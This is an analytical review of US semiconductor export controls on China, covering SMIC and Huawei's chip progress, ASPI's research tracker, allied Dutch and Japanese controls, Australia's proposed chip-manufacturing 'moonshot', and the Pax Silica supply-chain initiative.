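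The institute expects SMIC to have enough machines to meet Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies (individual pieces of processor silicon). It estimates that the roughly 90 immersion lithography machines that Chinese firms bought in 2024 could by themselves process several million 7 nm wafers. If a wafer holds about 90 large dies and only a fifth of them work, Huawei's target takes roughly 90,000 wafers. On those figures, lithography machines do not limit Huawei's output this year, although many of them are presumably busy printing older chips. Memory and packaging, which the institute also lists as bottlenecks, are more likely limits.

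### The 5 nm forecast

The Strategist article said China could make 5 nm chips with DUV machines "by 2025 or 2026". N+3, the most advanced SMIC process with a published teardown, appeared in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart for clients, classed N+3 as an improved 7 nm process in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

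Ahmad and Wagner measured the density of SMIC's process at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a refined version of its 7 nm process. They think a further SMIC process could reach about 138 million, the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, without EUV lithography. But they expect that step to take longer and cost more than the last one.

The forecast was right about the direction but probably too early. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute still described SMIC's 5 nm process as in development. However, the article said only that China "could" get there, and it assumed that export restrictions would not change. Washington tightened them in December 2024, including on software that adapts DUV machines for repeated patterning.

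The Kirin 9030 also performs worse than its transistor density suggests. Ahmad and Wagner found that it performs like the chip in an Android flagship phone from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Huawei's designs and SMIC's manufacturing both contribute to the gap.

Huawei's latest approach is to stack circuits using a technique called LogicFolding. It splits a block of logic across two or more pieces of silicon and bonds them face to face, which shortens the wires between transistors and saves time and energy. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026), another Global Times report, describes the first phone processor to use the technique, released in September, and Huawei's claim of a 42 per cent gain in phone performance.

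Stacking makes density claims hard to compare. Huawei counts all the transistors above a given area, and on that basis it aims for 295 million per square millimetre by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to an AMD processor due in 2026 and got 460 million.

### How far behind, and whom the rules covered

The Strategist article put China "only a generation behind" the frontier, but it compared a 7 nm chip with Apple's 3 nm chip. Those are two generations apart, with 5 nm between them. China was also five years behind, counting from TSMC's first 7 nm chips. TSMC has since moved to 2 nm, while SMIC is still between 7 and 5 nm, so the gap in nodes has grown.

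The performance gap between finished American and Chinese AI chips may also be growing. Feith told senators in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that company roadmaps suggested they could be up to 17 times as powerful by 2027.

The article also describes the October 2022 rules as "targeted specifically at Huawei" and SMIC, a description that fits the earlier Entity List decisions better. A MERICS timeline marks October 2022 as the point when Washington moved to country-wide controls, "not just certain entities". Alibaba and Tencent also lost access to Nvidia's best chips. The description is more accurate for DUV machines, because many of the restrictions on them still depend on the buyer. For that reason, the American Enterprise Institute wants a presumption of refusal for all of China.

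### What ASPI's research tracker measures

ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker places China much closer to the lead than the teardowns do. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) announced the latest edition on 31 March and reports that China leads research in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 in the previous edition. The Australian Computer Society's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* reports that China took the lead in advanced integrated circuit design and fabrication in the 2024 edition.

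The March article gives no separate figure for that category, but it reports that China produced 51.7 per cent of the most highly cited papers on wide and ultrawide bandgap semiconductors, which are materials for power electronics, not AI processors. ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot*, another datasheet, covers AI hardware and accelerators, where China also leads.

ASPI ranks countries by how many of the most-cited 10 per cent of papers in each field they produced over five years, which in this edition are 2021 to 2025. It warns of a high "technology monopoly risk" if the leading country has more than three times the output of its nearest rival and at least eight of the top ten institutions. By that test, China is close to a monopoly in 41 technologies, including AI hardware and accelerators.

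*The state of global chip research*, a separate count of papers by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found that China published more on chip design and fabrication between 2018 and 2023 than the next three countries combined. China also led in highly cited work.

"Monopoly" is a misleading word for a lead in citations. ASPI says the Tracker measures research effort, not a country's current level of technology. Japan ranks in the top five in only three of the 74 technologies, yet it is one of the few countries that make advanced chipmaking equipment. India ranks in the top five in 56 but has no factory that can make leading-edge chips. TSMC and ASML learned much of what they know about getting good yields from years of running factories and machines, and they have good reason not to publish it.

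ASPI treats research as an early sign of future capability, which is plausible, but the Tracker cannot be used to predict how long research will take to become capability. The Star's *Chinese universities are dominating global research on chips, US report says* (2025) quotes the Georgetown researchers' more modest conclusion that the United States might not be able to keep its advantage through export controls.

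### Whether the controls backfired

China still depends heavily on imported lithography machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The machines also need specialist maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site.

China has made more progress with other equipment. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Wessner and two colleagues, estimates that Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, and has reached 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition. Chinese-made chips of all kinds met about 30 per cent of domestic demand in 2025, against an official target of 70 per cent. The market research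 firm TrendForce projects that domestic AI chips will have 50 per cent of the Chinese market in 2026, though that share is a poor measure of how competitive they are, because Beijing is resisting Nvidia's chips.

Chinese lithography is well behind. In 2023 the Chinese toolmaker SMEE expected to have a 28 nm machine on the market by the end of the year. In 2026 SMIC was still testing a domestic immersion machine of that class, which it hopes to use to make 7 nm chips through repeated patterning. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV prototype with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. They would still need to make it reliable enough for a factory, which took ASML many years.

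The AI Frontiers article argues that the controls delayed China's progress. It says that without American pressure, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, and probably many more, and would then have become the largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Nobody can verify this scenario, but it starts from a real sale that the Dutch government blocked. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) agrees that the EUV ban has held, but warns that the older machines have put Huawei close to making millions of advanced AI chips.

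The CSIS article argues that the controls mainly sped up localisation. China had spent heavily on its chip industry since 2014, but its companies kept buying better foreign products. The controls made foreign supply unreliable, which pushed these companies to buy Chinese products when subsidies had not. The jump in Chinese toolmakers' market share after years of slow progress supports this. But the article also says that the gains probably come mostly from equipment for older chips, and that the controls have effectively kept China from going beyond 7 nm. It also mentions a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022, but this is weak evidence of the controls' effect because the main ones arrived only in October that year.

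The controls seem to have both slowed China at the frontier and given its toolmakers customers they had struggled to win. Whether that was a good trade depends mostly on when the delay matters. People who expect the next few years of AI to be decisive will accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s more readily than those who expect a longer contest.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, on the government's orders, so sanctions on SMIC alone will achieve less than before.

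The American Enterprise Institute's proposal to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China would sharpen the trade-off. A servicing ban could start to reduce output within months, including at factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Those factories are among the customers with the least reason to try a Chinese lithography machine today, but a ban would give them a reason to do so.

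## Australian and allied alignment with American controls

A ban on servicing ASML's machines in China would need either Dutch cooperation or an American rule that reached the company without it. An ally can support the American chip controls in three ways:

- passing matching controls of its own
- complying with American rules that apply abroad
- adding industrial capacity, so that the partners depend less on China or on a few factories in Taiwan

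Writers for ASPI want the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to restrict sales to China, because their companies make chips and machines that China needs. They ask Australia for industrial capacity, in the form of a chip factory in the 2022 and 2023 articles and minerals, energy and data centres more recently. They do not ask Canberra to pass its own chip controls in any of these articles. They also say little about compliance, perhaps because Australia has no choice. Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access covers Australian data centres whether or not Canberra agrees.

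### Dutch and Japanese controls

Most allies designed their export laws to stop the spread of weapons, not to slow a rival's chip industry. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 paper by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, explains that these laws largely follow international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Adding an item to its lists requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years. The arrangement also rules out targeting any one country.

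The Netherlands and Japan used their own powers to control more chipmaking equipment in 2023. The Dutch government relied on a clause in EU law that lets member states restrict exports for public security, and began requiring licences for equipment it had not previously controlled. Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law. Since both governments had these powers all along, the paper concludes that missing legal authority cannot fully explain why they were slow to act.

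The new Dutch and Japanese controls were weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told senators in February 2023 that they would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, whereas American rules stop Americans from doing so. They also lacked an equivalent of the Entity List and any special controls on items that China would use to build its own chipmaking machines. According to Reuters, Japan did not presume that it would refuse licences.

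Controls that apply only to exports from a country's own territory can also push production abroad. CSIS gives the example of Japan's 2019 licensing rules for chip chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries.

Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans for controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from those two countries. The timing suggests stockpiling before the controls took full effect, though some of the increase might have happened anyway because Chinese factories were expanding.

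Washington's alternative is to make foreign companies comply directly. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment containing any "US-origin" chip, a term that includes chips made with American machines. According to the CSIS analysis, that covers effectively every chip in the world. The same update restricted South Korean sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, with a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls, which gave Seoul an incentive to adopt them.

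### Offsetting the cost to allies

Alex Capri, a research fellow at the Hinrich Foundation, wrote in The Strategist's *The time is right for an Australian semiconductor moonshot* (January 2023) that the October 2022 controls had hurt ASML, Tokyo Electron, Samsung and TSMC as well as American toolmakers. He suggested that Washington could, in return, help its partners join a wave of new investment, such as TSMC's factory in Japan and Intel's US$85 billion of projects in six European countries.

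This was little compensation, because the six countries did not include the Netherlands and companies, rather than the US government, decided whether to build. TSMC's Japanese factory opened in 2024, but Intel cancelled its planned German and Polish plants in 2025.

Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues more directly that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs that its controls impose on allies. Japan's decision in 2023 was controversial in Tokyo, where some officials and business leaders feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of Chinese customers. Park also argues that American disputes over whether Nvidia should keep selling to China have made Washington's commitment less credible. The H200 sales add to this problem, because it is hard to ask a Dutch company to give up Chinese customers while the US government takes a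 share of Nvidia's sales to them.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws a similar warning from CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. As the list of controlled goods grew, enforcement weakened and members had more reason to defect, and the Soviet Union still got key technologies. Commercial pressure to defect is probably greater now, because the Soviet market never mattered to any Western company as much as China matters to ASML.

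### An ally with little chip trade to lose

The Strategist's *Australia can help fill the gap in the US semiconductor supply chain* (around December 2022) presents Australia's near-absence from the chip industry as an advantage. Samsung and TSMC rely on business with China, but Australia has no such business to protect, so it can support the alliance "without having to weigh trade against geopolitics".

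The article recommends that Australia and the United States work out how their allies could slow China's access to advanced chips and secure their own supply. It also proposes adding chip production to talks under AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The pact's second pillar covers advanced technologies, all of which depend on chips.

The "little to lose" argument is incomplete because it covers only the chip trade. China is Australia's largest trading partner and can retaliate against any Australian export. In 2020 it restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19.

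Laurenceson (2022), who directs the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, had already made a broader objection in October. He argued that the new American controls were a policy of containment, despite Washington's claims that their scope was narrow, and that measures that reduce China's growth will also reduce Australia's. He added that backing the controls would undercut Canberra's support for mutually agreed international rules. He quoted a 2019 remark by Peter Varghese, who later reviewed ASPI's funding, that containing China was "a policy dead end".

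Laurenceson wrote less than three weeks after the controls appeared and assumed they would have a large economic effect. Four years later, Chinese laboratories are only months behind American ones, so any damage to Australia through slower Chinese growth has probably been small. But if the controls start to work better, as ASPI's authors want, his objection gets stronger.

He also doubted that containment could preserve American primacy. Chinese income per person was then less than a third of the American level. If domestic reforms raised it to about half, China's economy would be roughly twice the size of America's, because China has about four times as many people. This is a reasonable point about long-run power, though it depends on reforms that may not come. It also doesn't address whether delaying Chinese military AI by a few years would be worthwhile.

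Laurenceson advised Australia to work with Southeast Asian countries that did not want to choose sides. Singapore's prime minister had just warned that the chip controls could lead to less trust and a less stable world. Singapore and the Philippines have since joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. This weakens Laurenceson's view that the region is reluctant to choose sides, although membership doesn't oblige either country to restrict sales to China.

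The "little to lose" argument works best for the kind of support ASPI's authors request, because building a chip factory in Australia would give Beijing less reason to retaliate than refusing to sell something to China would.

However, such a factory would do little for the American controls, which the article acknowledges mainly concern the advanced chips used for cloud computing and AI. The article proposes that Australia make "trailing-edge" chips, the older and slower kind found in appliances and weapons, and compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements and are useful in wireless equipment and solar panels. The factory would give the partners another source of these chips, but it would not make it harder for China to get advanced ones.

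The proposal has gaps even as a plan for secure supply. Many compound chips contain gallium, nearly all of which comes from China. The article cites Morse Micro as an example of existing Australian expertise and production capacity, but the company designs Wi-Fi chips and relies on outside factories to make them.

### The semiconductor "moonshot"

The proposal for an Australian chip factory comes from *Australia's semiconductor national moonshot*, a September 2022 ASPI report by Capri and Robert Clark, a former head of Australia's defence science organisation. A 2020 review quoted by the trade news site AuManufacturing had found no major Australian company whose core business was designing or making chips.

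*Australia's semiconductor moonshot* (2022), a summary in The Strategist of a report by the same authors, argues that this dependence leaves Australia exposed to shortages and to governments that use supply chains as weapons. It notes that Taiwan makes about 60 per cent of the world's chips and 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. It proposes A$1.5 billion in government grants, subsidies and tax offsets, which it says could mobilise A$5 billion of manufacturing activity.

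The plan would start with the Australian National Fabrication Facility, a network of eight research centres that can make chips only in research quantities. A further A$400 million would let some of them build pilot lines, where engineers learn to make a chip repeatedly and with a good yield. The hope is that a foreign manufacturer would then build a commercial factory nearby, for around A$2 billion, to use the centres' staff and equipment. Work would begin with compound chips, where Australian research is strong, then move to older kinds of silicon chip and, much later, to advanced ones.

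The expected return is about A$3.30 of manufacturing for every public dollar, which is plausible by American standards. In a January 2023 article, Capri credits the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about US$53 billion in public money, with prompting more than US$200 billion of private investment. But the United States already had big chipmakers, suppliers and customers, while Australia would be paying to attract its first.

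The case for the plan also relies on the risk that a war would stop production in Taiwan and cut Australia off from advanced processors. The plan would not remove that risk for decades. A factory making older chips could not replace those processors, though it could protect some supplies for cars, medical devices and defence equipment. Some people would rather concentrate on chip design, but Capri and Clark reply that leaving manufacturing to others works only "in a perfect, rules-based world". This is a fair reason to want some domestic production, but it doesn't show that a single factory would make the particular chips Australia ran short of.

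A second ASPI report, in 2023, dealt with the shortage of skilled workers. Munro, Capri and Clark (2023) summarised it in *Securing the talent for Australia’s semiconductor-manufacturing moonshot* and were more specific about the factory. It would make chips at 90 to 130 nanometres, a generation that leading manufacturers introduced in the early 2000s. They expected the global industry to need at least a million more skilled workers in 2030 than in 2021, and acknowledged that Australia had too few. Their first recommendation was a national semiconductor strategy with financial incentives. They also wanted universities and manufacturers to train people together, and AUKUS partners to identify shared shortages.

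### Doubts about the factory

Marina Zhang, a colleague of Laurenceson's at the Australia-China Relations Institute, questioned the plan a month after it appeared. In her article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *A “Moonshot” Strategy of Manufacturing Semiconductors*, she pointed out that the United States was struggling to bring chipmaking home even with far more money. Australia has a small domestic market and few global technology companies. Skilled workers take decades to develop, and lasting relationships between suppliers and customers take even longer.

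She also doubted that the split with China would create an opening for newcomers. South Korea sent 60 per cent of its chip exports to China in 2021 and had reasons to keep its position ambiguous, so the friendly chipmaking countries that Australia hoped to join were not very united. She expected China's share of the market for older chips, the kind Australia could realistically make, to grow rapidly.

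A foreign partner could bring engineers and customers, which would solve some of these problems. But a new Australian factory would still have to compete on price with subsidised Chinese ones, and the government might have to keep supporting it long after the first A$1.5 billion.

The federal government does not appear to have adopted the national strategy that the 2023 report recommended. New South Wales set up a bureau to help chip companies, and it has worked with universities and Taiwan's chip industry. In 2024 the federal and Queensland governments committed A$940 million to PsiQuantum, which plans to build a quantum computer in Brisbane but has its chips made in an American factory.

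The closest project to the moonshot is an A$900 million factory proposed for Toowoomba, Queensland. Queensland Semiconductor Initiative's *Australian Industry Participation Plan Summary* (2025), an April draft from the company behind the project, describes it as Australia's first commercial chip foundry, for both compound and silicon chips. That wording implies that Australia still had no commercial foundry two and a half years after the moonshot report.

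In *Japan’s semiconductor push and strategic opportunities for Australia*, a brief for the Perth USAsia Centre, Magunna recommends that Australia make a less ambitious contribution by supplying critical minerals to Japan's reviving chip industry. This would use Australia's existing strengths but leave the country as dependent on imported chips as before.

### Australia's own export law

Australia has tightened its export controls since the moonshot reports, mainly to ease defence trade within AUKUS. In January 2023 Capri endorsed calls in Washington for Congress to exempt Australia from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on arms exports. Since September 2024 the three AUKUS countries have allowed licence-free trade with one another in many military and dual-use goods.

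The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 was Australia's part of the deal. Australian law already required permits to export items on the Defence and Strategic Goods List, which covers weapons and many dual-use goods, including some electronics and computers. The Act extended the permit system to three other activities: sharing listed technology with certain foreign nationals inside Australia, passing on some listed items abroad after their export from Australia, and providing foreigners with services related to military items. The Act makes exceptions for Britain, the United States and, in some cases, other trusted countries.

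Australia's export controls do not match the American chip controls. The Australian list mostly follows international agreements and applies regardless of destination, and Australia has no equivalent of the American ban on supplying advanced chip factories in China. The Act could still affect the moonshot, because the university laboratories central to that plan may now need a permit to share listed chipmaking technology with a Chinese researcher in Australia, unless the work counts as fundamental research.

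### Pax Silica and the problem of implementation

Pax Silica offers Australia a way to contribute without a chip factory. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, records their promise to cooperate in areas from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. Its wording on export controls is cautious. The signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, which leaves each free to keep its own rules.

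John Coyne of ASPI gave the initiative a mixed review in The Strategist four days later. He welcomed its attention to the whole supply chain, but wrote that the challenge was "no longer alignment; it is implementation", and identified four weaknesses:

- Australia already belonged to more than 30 agreements on critical minerals, technology and economic security. Signing another was easy, and turning one into investment was not.
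- The declaration did not guarantee demand. Mines and refineries need long-term purchase contracts, price floors or government stockpiles before private investors will take the risk.
- Competing with subsidised Chinese producers could mean years of losses. Investors needed to know that governments would keep supporting them when prices fell.
- A broad agenda gave many governments and agencies a chance to block progress, especially if nobody decided which country would refine, manufacture or buy.

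Coyne advised Australia to choose a few projects, in areas such as minerals processing and energy for computing, and negotiate firm purchase and investment deals for them.

He is persuasive about industry, but his conclusion that alignment is no longer the problem doesn't apply to export controls. Governments that agree on supply chains can still have quite different rules on what their companies may sell to China, as the Dutch and Japanese controls show.

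Pax Silica has since grown quickly. By its second summit in June 2026, it had 24 member countries, as well as the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean defends the initiative but reports complaints that it is non-binding, lacks focus, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

Funding has been slower to arrive. In March the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million of support. Bureaucracy Times, a small specialist outlet, could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also could not confirm, as of 17 November, that anyone had won the Panama contract.

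On 15 November ten members, including Australia, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. It sets out common definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, calls for stronger enforcement of national policies and proposes five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). It creates no automatic trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose governments have the most direct authority over ASML and TSMC, did not sign.

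Of these steps, the fund comes closest to what Coyne asked for, but it would be small even if fully paid. Its US$250 million would be shared among projects in many countries and is less than half the cost of the proposed Toowoomba factory. Australia's part in the initiative is also unsettled. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*, a 2026 commentary, warns that other members will come to see the country only as a source of minerals unless it makes an early case for its data centres and other technology.
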